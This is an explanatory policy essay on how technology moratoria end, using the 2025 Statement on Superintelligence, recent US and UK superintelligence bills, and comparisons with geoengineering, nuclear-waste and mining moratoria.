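# Ending a Moratorium on a Technology: Conditions, Measurement and Who Decides

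## What a moratorium is and how one can end

A moratorium on a technology is a temporary prohibition that lasts until a date passes, a fact changes or somebody with authority lifts it. Scientists have adopted moratoria on their own experiments, and governments have adopted them on nuclear tests, whaling and mining in Antarctica. Some lasted months, others have lasted decades, and at least one became a permanent ban. How long a moratorium lasts depends a good deal on what has to happen before it ends and who decides whether that has happened.

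The best-known current proposal is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a one-sentence appeal that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, released on October 22, 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The prohibition would stay in place until two conditions were met: a "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and also "strong public buy-in". About 65,000 people had signed by the end of that month, according to the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, and researchers employed at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

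The two conditions are very incomplete as terms for ending a prohibition. "Scientific consensus" could mean agreement among AI safety researchers, everyone who publishes on machine learning, or scientists at large, and these groups might well give different answers. The public could mean Americans, Chinese people, or all of humanity. The conditions also don't define how broad the consensus or how strong the public support must be. No person or institution is responsible for announcing that the conditions have been met, so the prohibition could continue for years after they were met, or end because someone who wanted it to end claimed they had been.

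Some of this vagueness is deliberate. The organisers wanted to show how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence, and left the drafting of a law for later. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* recounts the quarrel that followed. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply written "never". He objected to waiting for proof of safety, because he could not see how research would go on in the meantime. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of a petition, but it helps less with how the prohibition would end. A legislature can define "child" when it drafts the law, but if a prohibition lasts until there is a consensus, somebody must later judge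 whether that consensus exists.

Small changes in wording already matter. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), from a coalition that includes the institute and several American unions, repeated both conditions. But in the text on the campaign page, Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, the consensus must be that superintelligence "can be done safely", where the 2025 statement has "will be done". Researchers could agree that a safe method exists, which would satisfy "can", but still doubt that developers will use it, which "will" also requires. Judging whether developers will use it means forecasting the behavior of companies and governments as much as that of computers.

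An earlier appeal by the same institute specified a minimum length for the pause, whereas the 2025 statement has no date. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared protocols ensuring that new systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter did not specify what would happen if the protocols were not ready after six months. They almost certainly would not have been, since the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) conceded that the coordination the organisers had in mind would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

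### Moratorium, ban and regulation

Readers of the 2025 statement disagree about whether it proposes a ban, a moratorium or something else. A signatory writing in Asia Times called it a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called it a moratorium, and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described it as a ban that would last "until" the technology is safe. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, told Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

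The legal scholars Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, define a moratorium as a temporary or provisional prohibition of a specified activity. They were studying proposals to suspend climate engineering, the deliberate alteration of the global climate, and found the existing literature on moratoria thin and confused. The word comes from Roman law, where an imperial edict could postpone a debt without cancelling it. A moratorium must be provisional, but nobody needs to have written down how it ends. Afterwards the activity may resume freely, resume under controls or stay forbidden for good. By this definition the 2025 statement proposes a moratorium, regardless of what some of its signatories hope for.

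A ban is permanent. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders presented in September 2026, for example, would outlaw superintelligence for good, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). A moratorium can also amount to a ban if nobody can meet the conditions for lifting it. In SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria*, a guide to proposals for restricting solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet), Josh Horton points out that these conditions range from permissive to so onerous or undefined that the moratorium is a de facto ban. Horton groups the proposed International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering with bans because its backers call its duration open to debate but describe no way of lifting it.

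Critics can make the same charge against the 2025 statement. One reader, commenting under Mowshowitz's post, asked whether any technology since fire had ever met both conditions. The answer depends on how much agreement each condition requires, which the statement does not specify. A bare majority in one opinion poll would be easy to get, but unanimity among computer scientists would be impossible. Similar conditions have been proposed outside AI. In 2024, the European Commission's chief scientific advisers proposed that an EU moratorium on solar geoengineering should end only if there is a scientific and political consensus.

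Regulation, by contrast, lets an activity continue under rules. It is hard to distinguish from a moratorium when the rule is "not until you have shown that it is safe". In The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a podcast debate with Ball, Tegmark explained how such conditions might work. A company would have to convince independent experts with no financial stake that its system's benefits outweigh its harms, much as drug makers do now. Ball replied that this was a licensing regime, no longer a ban on superintelligence, and Tegmark largely agreed.

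A licensing agency rules on one product at a time and can refuse the next one, whereas lifting a moratorium frees the whole activity. A panel persuaded by one company also represents much less agreement than a broad consensus of scientists. The limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026 are closer to licensing. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the leaders want laboratories to agree on how far superintelligence may go, with safeguards in place before each step up.

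### Scope, actors and termination conditions

Herzog and Parson describe any moratorium by three features: its scope (the activities it suspends), its actors (the people who adopt it and the people it binds), and its termination conditions (which determine when it ends).

The scope of a moratorium can determine whether it can end. If the purpose is to learn whether an activity is safe, the moratorium has to prohibit the dangerous work but allow the research needed to find out. This was fairly easy for early gene-splicing experiments and for work on dangerous viruses, because the main fear was an escape from the laboratory and people could study containment without running the risky experiments. Ball thinks superintelligence is a harder case because somebody has to build at least large parts of it to find out whether it is safe. Under a prohibition, only an officially approved group could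 do so, and Ball considers that monopoly a danger in itself.

Climate engineering poses a similar problem, because a small outdoor trial differs from full deployment only in degree. Parson and the physicist David Keith suggested two thresholds, one above which the moratorium applies and a much lower one below which research may proceed. They left the rules for activity between the two to be decided later. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose much the same design for AI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs alone. This makes the scope measurable but does not answer Ball's objection, since the experiments that would reveal most about a superintelligence may be above the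 upper threshold.

A group can impose a moratorium on itself, as scientists have done, but it can then usually enforce the rule only by persuasion. A government can use funding or law. The 2023 letter appealed first to the laboratories and then to the state. The 2025 statement is not addressed to anyone in particular.

Termination conditions come in three kinds, and moratoria often combine them:

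- **A duration.** In 2000 the United States and Mexico agreed to a ten-year halt to drilling along a new seabed boundary in the Gulf of Mexico.
- **An external fact.** Herzog and Parson imagine a moratorium on climate engineering that ends if observed global warming passes 2.5 degrees Celsius.
- **A decision procedure.** Another of their illustrations is a moratorium that ends when a majority of the participants vote to end it at their annual meeting.

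The 2025 conditions, consensus and buy-in, are facts about what people think, so they are harder to measure than a physical quantity such as temperature. The phrase "not lifted before" also makes them necessary for ending the prohibition, but not sufficient. Even if both were met, the text would not require anyone to lift the prohibition, and someone would still have to decide whether to do so.

### What evidence of safety can and cannot end

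Herzog and Parson examined twelve moratoria adopted since the mid-twentieth century and sorted them by purpose. Some give people time to assess and control a risk. Some mark a stage in a conflict of principle, where opponents think the activity is wrong whatever its consequences. Others are bargaining tools that stop the parties from gaining an advantage while they negotiate. Seven cases clearly fit one purpose, and five are mixed.

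| Purpose | Clean cases | Mixed cases with an element of it |
|---|---|---|
| Managing a risk | Recombinant DNA; experiments that make viruses more dangerous | Dumping radioactive waste at sea; whaling; human cloning; EU approval of genetically modified crops |
| Conflict of principle | Fetal and embryo research | Dumping radioactive waste at sea; whaling; human cloning; Antarctic mining |
| Bargaining | Antarctic territorial claims; nuclear tests; US–Mexican oil and gas; trade complaints over intellectual property | Antarctic mining; EU approval of genetically modified crops |

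There are only twelve cases, and all five from science and technology come from biology. Purposes are also hard to identify, since people on the same side can want a moratorium for different reasons and may not admit to the real one. Even so, sorting moratoria by purpose explains why reassuring evidence about safety ends some but not others.

When a moratorium responds to an uncertain risk, evidence about that risk bears directly on the reason for stopping. Biologists suspended certain recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and resumed most of them the next year under safety rules. But people outside the field also have to find the evidence convincing. Thirty-nine influenza researchers paused work on a more transmissible bird flu virus in January 2012 and announced a year later that they would resume it in countries with approved guidelines. Critics saw this as a small group of insiders justifying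 their own work. The US government suspended funding for such experiments in October 2014, after safety lapses at several federal laboratories.

A finding of low risk does not address an objection of principle, as the dispute over dumping radioactive waste at sea shows. In 1983 the parties to the London Convention, the treaty on marine dumping, adopted a voluntary moratorium while experts assessed the danger. The experts reached no conclusion on low-level waste, so in 1985 the parties extended the moratorium indefinitely and set up a new panel. After six years, that panel found no evidence of significant harm, though it hedged enough for both sides to quote it. In 1993 the parties banned the practice anyway, with five abstentions and no votes against. Greenpeace had argued from early on that dumping raised social and moral issues as well as environmental ones, and public pressure had moved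 most governments by then. The whaling moratorium likewise stayed in place after scientists found that hunters could safely take some stocks.

People who support a moratorium cannot always tell whether they do so out of caution or on principle. Herzog and Parson note that someone who demands near-certainty behaves just like someone who objects on principle, because no assessment removes all doubt. The moratorium in the Gulf of Mexico was instead a bargaining moratorium. It existed because Mexico feared that American companies would drain shared reservoirs from their own side, so proof that drilling was safe would not have ended it. It ended once the two countries had a treaty on developing the reservoirs together.

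The superintelligence proposal has elements of all three. Bengio signed on the grounds that scientists must first work out how to design systems that cannot harm people, which is a risk-management argument. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called superintelligence "unacceptably dangerous and immoral", and proof that it could be controlled would address the danger but not his moral objection. The bargaining element comes from laboratories that would each slow down if the others did. Risk management is probably the largest element, since staff at the companies signed, and Herzog and Parson expect that insiders would never support a moratorium based on principle alone. Still, a scientific consensus would not satisfy the whole coalition, because people who share Moore's moral objection could keep pressing it through the requirement of public buy-in.

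### Four questions about any ending

Arguments about ending a moratorium often run together four questions that have different answers.

The 2023 letter made the end of its moratorium depend mainly on time, while the 2025 statement makes it depend on both agreement among scientists and public support. Neither condition is the same as safety. Scientists can agree that a system is safe and be wrong, or most of them can doubt a system that is safe.

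If a moratorium ends on a set date, anyone can tell from the calendar when it is over. Measuring consensus requires a list of experts, a precise proposition to put to them and a threshold for sufficient agreement. Buy-in requires a separate test. The institute's poll recorded support for a prohibition when it launched the statement, but that does not measure consent to ending one.

Someone has to certify that the condition for ending a moratorium is met, and American research on embryos stalled because no one could. In 1975 the government lifted a moratorium on funding such research, on the condition that an Ethics Advisory Board review each proposal. The board's charter and money ran out in 1980 and nobody renewed them. Without a board to review proposals, the moratorium was effectively back until Congress replaced it with a legal prohibition in 1985.

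The body that certifies a fact need not have the power to act on it. The experts on ocean dumping reported to governments, which then voted as they liked. Under Tegmark's proposal for AI, the independent experts who judge the evidence also approve the product. Scher and colleagues would give control of their agreement to an executive council that begins with two members, the United States and China, and they expect that the halt could last for decades.

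## How the end of a moratorium is written into its terms

In 2026 legislators in Washington and London began to draft the terms that the 2025 statement had left open. Two American bills and one British bill, none of which is law, set terms for suspending or forbidding work on advanced AI. The sponsors share many of the concerns in the statement, and one bill quotes it, but none of the bills makes scientific consensus or public buy-in the test for ending a prohibition.

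### The American bills

The older of the two is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March. It would halt the construction and upgrading of data centres that run AI at scale, including any above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* presented this as a "reasonable pause". Building could resume only after Congress had enacted one or more laws that "ensure" the following:

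- The federal government reviews AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, civil rights or the future of humanity.
- Workers share in the economic gains, through policies that prevent job losses to AI and spread the companies' wealth.
- Any data centre built afterwards raises nobody's electricity bill, does no harm to the climate or the environment, takes no subsidy, creates union jobs and has the consent of the communities it affects.

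One of those laws must also expressly terminate the moratorium.

The list is close to impossible to satisfy if read literally. A law can compensate people who lose their jobs to AI, but it is hard to picture one that prevents the losses. The requirement of express termination matters more, because it means the moratorium ends when Congress votes to end it. Otherwise, a company could argue in court that the laws already passed satisfied the list, and a judge would have to decide whether workers were gaining enough from robotics. Under Herzog and Parson's distinction, the condition for ending the moratorium is therefore a decision procedure, although it looks like a set of facts about the world.

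The bill would give Congress some information for that decision by requiring the Secretary of Energy to report every quarter on each data centre's water and energy use, emissions, noise, wages and jobs. The required contents do not include consumers' electricity bills or anything relevant to whether AI products are safe. A separate section would prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centres or large-scale training to any country without comparable laws. That prohibition would end country by country, and a law ending the construction moratorium would not lift it.

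In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar followed with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced AI. Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), citing the sponsors' section-by-section summary, reports that the pause would start at once and cover systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. That is ten times the level at which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

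The wording of this condition changed during the month. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page outline by Sanders and Casar from early September, would have ended the pause once the regulator was "up and running" with clear rules and "model review processes". Full staffing is a stricter test. Under both versions, the pause ends when the regulator is ready. Nobody has to show before then that any AI system is safe, because the department would assess that afterwards, one company at a time.

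Readiness is easier to observe than consensus, but politicians can manipulate it, because Congress has to fund the posts and the president has to fill the senior ones. An administration that disliked the pause could staff the department quickly and issue rules that were short, clear and lax, while one that liked the pause could prolong it by leaving a few offices empty. But the design gives the companies a strong reason to want the new regulator open on time, when they might otherwise lobby against it.

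The ban on superintelligence has no such condition, so its definition of superintelligence matters a great deal. The early outline covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which arguably describes models already on sale. According to Stan, the bill as introduced covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Because the ban is permanent, a company that wanted to escape it would argue that its system falls outside the definition. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of AI companies endorsed it.

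### The British draft

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the British Parliament in September 2026. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes it as a first step toward an international agreement. It is a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes. According to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, the government will not back the bill but is looking at narrower measures.

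ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate a superintelligence, with sentences of up to life in prison. The same penalties would apply to work on automating AI research. The bill has no clause for lifting these prohibitions, and several clauses prevent evidence of safety from creating an exception. A developer could not argue in defense that the work followed a code of practice for reducing the risk, or that it was an adjunct to other research. A court deciding whether someone had been reckless would give no credit for precautions meant to manage the dangers of a superintelligence rather than prevent its development.

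The draft defines a superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Because the definition depends on what a system could do, an obedient system with those abilities would probably still count. So even if every computer scientist agreed that superintelligence was controllable, the offence would remain in force until Parliament changed the law.

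The draft specifies much more carefully how its lesser powers end. The Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction ordering a company to stop an activity when one of its systems nears a dangerous level of skill at, say, hacking or manipulating people. A direction could last six months at most. To renew it for up to six more, the Home Secretary would have to review it, find that the danger persists and lay the reasons before Parliament. The draft does not limit the number of renewals or require Parliament to vote on them. A suspension notice, for companies that the Home Secretary believes have broken the rules or are likely to, would specify its own duration, with no upper limit.

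It makes sense for emergency directions to have the tightest time limit, since they can apply to a company that has done nothing wrong. But the draft's largest prohibition has no ending, which makes it a ban rather than a moratorium. That fits poorly with Sobel's own case for it. Writing for PoliticsHome, Sobel cited the view of Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, that the best plan is not to build superintelligent AI "yet", and added that the bill "gives legs to this plan".

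### Conditions for solar geoengineering

Diplomats and scientific advisers have written terms for solar geoengineering over a longer period. Their prohibitions are mostly provisional, with loose conditions for ending them, which is the opposite of ControlAI's approach.

In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main treaty on protecting species and ecosystems, adopted Decision X/33. It invites governments to ensure that no climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place "until there is an adequate scientific basis on which to justify such activities" and until governments have given "appropriate consideration" to the environmental, social, economic and cultural effects. Small studies in a controlled setting are exempt. The decision is not legally binding, and it has no procedure for deciding when the science is adequate.

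Its terms also leave unclear when it ends. The restriction applies "in the absence of" effective global regulation. If countries agreed on such regulation, the restriction might end because that condition no longer held, or it might continue until the science was adequate too. Nobody has had to choose between these interpretations, because the regulation doesn't exist.

The Climate Overshoot Commission, a group of former political leaders and senior officials, recommended a narrower moratorium in 2023. It would cover deployment and large outdoor experiments that risk significant harm across borders, while governments expanded research and held talks on governing the technology. This partly answers the complaint that a moratorium blocks the research needed to end it. Research and talks can inform a decision to lift the moratorium, but they do not settle how good the results would have to be.

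In 2024, the European Commission's chief scientific advisers proposed that experts reassess the evidence every five to ten years, alongside their condition of scientific and political consensus. This schedule guarantees a review, but the moratorium stays in force if the experts are late or divided.

### What happens if nobody acts

The default rule determines whether a moratorium lapses or continues if nobody acts. A sunset clause makes it lapse on a set date unless someone renews it. Under most of the terms above, it continues until someone acts to end it.

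| Prohibition | What would end it | Who could end it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre moratorium (US bill) | Laws with the listed aims, one of which terminates it | Congress | Continues |
| Pause on advanced AI (US bill) | A staffed department with clear rules | The department, once it has people and money | Continues |
| Superintelligence bans (US bill, UK draft) | No stated condition | The legislature, by repeal | Continues |
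| Emergency direction (UK draft) | Its period runs out | The Home Secretary | Lapses within six months |
| Biodiversity decision of 2010 | Adequate science and consideration of effects | No named judge; the parties could adopt a new decision | Continues |
| EU moratorium proposed in 2024 | Scientific and political consensus | EU lawmakers, presumably | Continues, with periodic reviews |

The default matters most where blocking is easy. In the US Senate, 41 of the 100 members can stop most bills by refusing to close debate. That lets 41 senators preserve a moratorium that stays until Congress lifts it, or end one that lapses unless Congress renews it. If the Senate stayed split 50 to 50, the first kind would last indefinitely and the second would lapse. In Britain, a government with a solid majority can usually pass either a repeal or a renewal, so the default makes less difference. It also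 matters in bodies that require large majorities. The International Whaling Commission needs three-quarters of the votes to change its catch limits, so slightly more than a quarter of the voting members can keep the whaling moratorium going.

A moratorium that lapses unless it is renewed favours the people who want to resume. They can keep hiring and planning while they wait, and they need to block renewal only once, while supporters of the moratorium must win every time. If the moratorium instead continues until it is lifted, its opponents must assemble a majority for a technology whose benefits nobody has yet seen, though AI companies are better placed to do this than most industries.

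Sunset clauses have not always kept moratoria short. From 1981 Congress prohibited oil leasing off parts of the American coast, and later off most of it, through a clause in the annual spending bill. The clause expired each year, and Congress renewed it until 2008. The government needs a spending bill to stay open, and copying the previous year's clause was easier than fighting over it, so renewal became routine. Congress finally let the clause expire a few months after petrol prices hit a record, without any new finding about oil spills. Congress has also renewed a prohibition on federal funding for research that destroys embryos every year since 1996, and Switzerland has repeatedly extended a moratorium on growing genetically modified crops.

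The offshore case suggests that a sunset clause makes the end of a moratorium depend on the politics of the month it expires. That is tolerable if people can reverse a mistake. If an oil moratorium lapses too early, Congress can reimpose it, and the damage is limited to whatever the new wells have done. Anyone who thinks a superintelligence might escape human control has a strong reason to want a moratorium on it to continue by default, because there might be no second chance to impose one. That default would also delay the technology's benefits, including the "medical breakthroughs" that Casar, by Roll Call's account, hopes AI will bring. The strength of this argument depends on how likely one thinks an irreversible mistake is.

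A legislature can soften either default by requiring a vote on a fixed date. Members would then have to take a position, and neither side could win by keeping the question off the agenda. None of the three AI bills guarantees such a vote on its main prohibition.

### Why a legislature cannot bind its successors

A legislature that writes these terms into a statute cannot force a later legislature to respect them. The later legislature has the same authority and can repeal the statute by ordinary law. Otherwise, a party about to lose an election could enact policies that voters could not undo. In Britain this rule follows from the sovereignty of Parliament. In the United States, Chief Justice John Marshall accepted it for general legislation in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), although the Court held that Georgia could not take back land it had already granted. Constitutions can bind legislatures,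 and sometimes contracts and vested rights can too.

Britain's Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 set almost exactly this sort of condition. A prime minister who wanted an early election generally needed the votes of two-thirds of all MPs. Boris Johnson tried three times in the autumn of 2019 and fell short. His government then introduced a short bill that set an election date despite the Act. The bill needed only a simple majority, and the election took place that December.

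A future Congress could likewise repeal the data centre moratorium in one sentence, without having protected any workers or electricity customers. It may not even have to end the moratorium expressly, as the terms demand. In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court considered an 1871 statute under which lighter criminal penalties apply to earlier offences only if the new law expressly says so. The Court held that a later Congress could apply them by clear implication instead. By the same reasoning, a law that plainly authorised many new AI data centres could override the moratorium without mentioning it.

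"Permanent" in the Sanders and Casar bill therefore means that the ban has no expiry date. No ordinary statute could guarantee the "not lifted before" condition in the 2025 statement. A treaty would discourage reversal, since a country that broke it would have to answer to others. Both superintelligence bills would commit their governments to seeking such a treaty.

Exit terms in a statute still bind everyone except the legislature. Ministers, agencies, courts and companies have to follow them until the law changes. The Home Secretary could not extend an emergency direction for a year, and the president could not declare the data centre moratorium over. The terms also put political pressure on legislators. A senator who voted to resume building with none of the listed protections in place would have to explain why, and opponents could cite the list. But this guarantee is much weaker than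 a reader of the bills might expect, and it depends on voters continuing to care about the conditions.

### Do vague conditions amount to a de facto ban?

Horton argues that undefined conditions turn a moratorium into a de facto ban, and the 2010 biodiversity decision fits that criticism rather well. In the sixteen years since, the parties have not found the scientific basis adequate, and a government that wanted to deploy the technology would not know what evidence to give them.

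Parson replies that nobody can codify in advance the knowledge that would justify lifting such a moratorium. At the start, researchers don't know which risks will turn out to matter, so a precise test written then would probably measure the wrong thing. The imagined moratorium that ends at 2.5 degrees of warming, for example, has a precise condition, but it would end whether or not anyone had learned what reflecting sunlight does to rainfall. A similar problem arose in AI, where the 2023 letter set its threshold at GPT-4, which commercial models passed long ago.

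ControlAI seems to have reached a similar view about measurement. Under its draft, ministers could set test scores and thresholds for dangerous skills, but a score would count as evidence of a material improvement, never as conclusive evidence. The underlying standard is what a person with relevant expertise would think. Such standards are common in law. American drug makers must show that their products are "safe and effective", a phrase that the data centre bill borrows. No statute lists every fact that would prove this, yet the Food and Drug Administration approves dozens of new drugs a year.

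So a vague standard does not by itself turn a moratorium into a ban. The drug agency has a vague standard, but it also has staff who must give each applicant an answer. The American pause on funding risky virus experiments, which began in 2014, was to last until the government adopted a new policy on them. That condition did not specify what the policy should contain, but the government had to write the policy itself, and it did so in December 2017 and lifted the pause. The biodiversity decision produces something like a de facto ban because its standard is vague, it names no one to decide whether the standard has been met, and the moratorium continues by default. A precise standard would not have prevented this. The aims in the data centre bill are fairly specific, and if Congress had to meet them all, building might never resume.

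Parson is right about the content of the test, but that doesn't justify leaving out a procedure. The argument also doesn't address the opposite danger, that a judge who is eager to resume ends the moratorium on very thin evidence. Supporters of a prohibition on superintelligence have as much reason to fear this as its opponents have to fear a ban in disguise. The organisers of the 2025 statement could keep "broad scientific consensus" as vague as it is and still specify who would judge it, the date of their first review and what happens if they split evenly, since none of these details requires knowing what a safe superintelligence looks like.

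## What "safe enough" could mean

Even if a moratorium names a judge and a review date, somebody has to decide what counts as safe. "Safe" could mean at least four things: that the technology has been proven to have some property, that its estimated risk is below a ceiling, that it has been used elsewhere without harm, or that waiting longer would do more harm than good. The choice matters because the same evidence can meet one standard and fail another.

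### Proof of a stated property

Mathematical proof is the strictest standard, and AI has recently made applying it to software much less work. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Anthropic's model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after having to fix bugs. Such work used to take experts years. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years. It doesn't matter much that an AI wrote the proofs because, as Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction*, a small, well-tested program checks each proof, rejects any that is invalid and makes the model try again.

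But a valid proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. One of the October proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs or several threads, or rule out the library returning a wrong answer without crashing. The proof is still very useful, because attackers often break into software through memory errors.

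Nobody has written a comparable property for superintelligence. It would need a precise definition of "controllable" that covers the system and the people and machines around it. If the definition missed something important, the proof would still pass the checker, and people would trust a system they shouldn't. Mowshowitz, who signed the 2025 statement, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe. Proofs could more plausibly cover parts of the problem, such as the software that confines a system during testing.

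### California's demonstrated technology

Laws that require a demonstration usually set a looser standard than mathematical proof. In 1976 California suspended construction of nuclear plants until there was a way to dispose of their waste. The California Public Resources Code's *Section 25524.2* (2019) bars the state's Energy Commission from certifying a new fission plant until it finds that there is "a demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste" and that the responsible federal agency has approved it. The law exempts the reactors at Diablo Canyon and San Onofre. The code's *Section 25524.1* (2019) sets a similar condition for plants that need their fuel rods reprocessed.

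Disposal must be permanent, but no working facility has to exist when the commission makes its finding. The commission reports to the Legislature and may start certifying plants after 100 legislative days, unless either house rejects the finding by majority vote. A house that rejects it must give reasons and, where possible, advise the commission on how to correct the problem. If the commission reconsiders and reaches the same conclusion, the Legislature can stop it only by passing a statute through both houses. Companies may apply for certificates in the meantime but may not start construction.

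California therefore has a standard, a certifying body and a way to handle disagreement, all of which the 2025 statement lacks. Yet the commission has never made the finding, according to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026). Only the federal government can meet the condition, not the state or the companies that might want to build reactors. The federal government is responsible for disposing of spent fuel and was supposed to start collecting it from power plants by 1998. Congress chose a site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but the programme ran into technical problems, lawsuits, poor management and rising costs. In June 2026 two Californian members of Congress complained at a hearing that their colleagues were still avoiding the question, as E&E News' *California Dems push Congress on nuclear waste* (2026) reported. Finland has built a deep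 repository for its own spent fuel, but this does not satisfy California's law unless an American agency approves the method.

The condition also covers only one of nuclear power's hazards. A reactor that could never melt down would still fail the condition if it produced high-level waste. Legally, the condition concerns economics rather than safety. The utility PG&E challenged it, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1983 on the grounds that the federal government decides whether reactors are safe, but a state may decide whether they make economic sense. The Court accepted that plants without a permanent waste site could bring unknown costs.

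Supporters and critics of the moratorium are now arguing about different questions. Haakon Williams of the Committee to Bridge the Gap, which opposes new reactors, says in Sierra Daily News' *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium* that the country is "no closer" to a responsible solution than it was fifty years ago. He is right that nobody has met the moratorium's condition. The Breakthrough Institute's *Clarifying the Record on AB 2647* objects to the condition itself, arguing that the moratorium does nothing about existing waste, which plants can safely store on site until a repository opens.

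Meanwhile, the drawbacks of waiting have grown. California wants all its electricity to be zero-carbon by 2045, and Penn (2026), in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*, reports that lawmakers are now much less worried about spent fuel than about missing that goal. In February 2026, Assembly member Lisa Calderon proposed exempting certain advanced reactors. Nuclear News' *California bill looks to craft advanced nuclear exception to moratorium* (2026) described this as effectively ending the moratorium. By May, lawmakers had changed the bill to call for a study instead, according to ExchangeMonitor's *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban* (2026). The April version required the Energy Commission to weigh costs, reliability, emissions and waste, and to recommend changes to the moratorium, according to the California Assembly Committee on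 Utilities and Energy's *AB 2647* (2026).

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2647* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September, orders the study and leaves the prohibition in force. In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry* (2026), Calderon says it will give the state the information for "a new choice". The 1976 condition does not take such information into account, because it covers waste but not what the state loses by waiting.

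### Wisconsin's clean record elsewhere

Wisconsin tried a different standard for mining. Zinc and copper often occur with sulfide minerals, which produce sulfuric acid when they meet air and water. The acid dissolves heavy metals and can carry them into streams long after a mine closes. The Wisconsin Legislature's *1997 Wisconsin Act 171* (1998) therefore stopped the state's Department of Natural Resources (DNR) from issuing permits to mine sulfide ore until it had verified two things:

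- A mine in such ore had operated for at least ten years without polluting groundwater or surface water.
- A mine in such ore had been closed for at least ten years without doing so.

The example mines had to be in the United States or Canada, in rock that could produce acid. The act defined pollution as damage that a legal proceeding had found to violate an environmental law, and a settlement counted even if the company admitted nothing. Officials could check this in public records, but a polluting mine might have no recorded violations if its regulators were lax. The legislature partly addressed this by also requiring monitoring data that showed no significant pollution. It excluded mines on the federal list of the worst contaminated sites and abandoned mines with nobody left to hold liable.

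The act passed by 29 votes to 3 in the Senate and 91 to 6 in the Assembly, according to the Sierra Club's *History and background*. Its supporters soon disagreed with officials about which mines were comparable. The Wisconsin Legislature's *Senate Bill 3*, as first introduced, would have required a mine in a "similar" ore body, but the final act omitted the word. According to the Wisconsin DNR's *1997 Act 171*, legislators repeatedly rejected amendments requiring similar geology, although the department's staff had suggested that wording.

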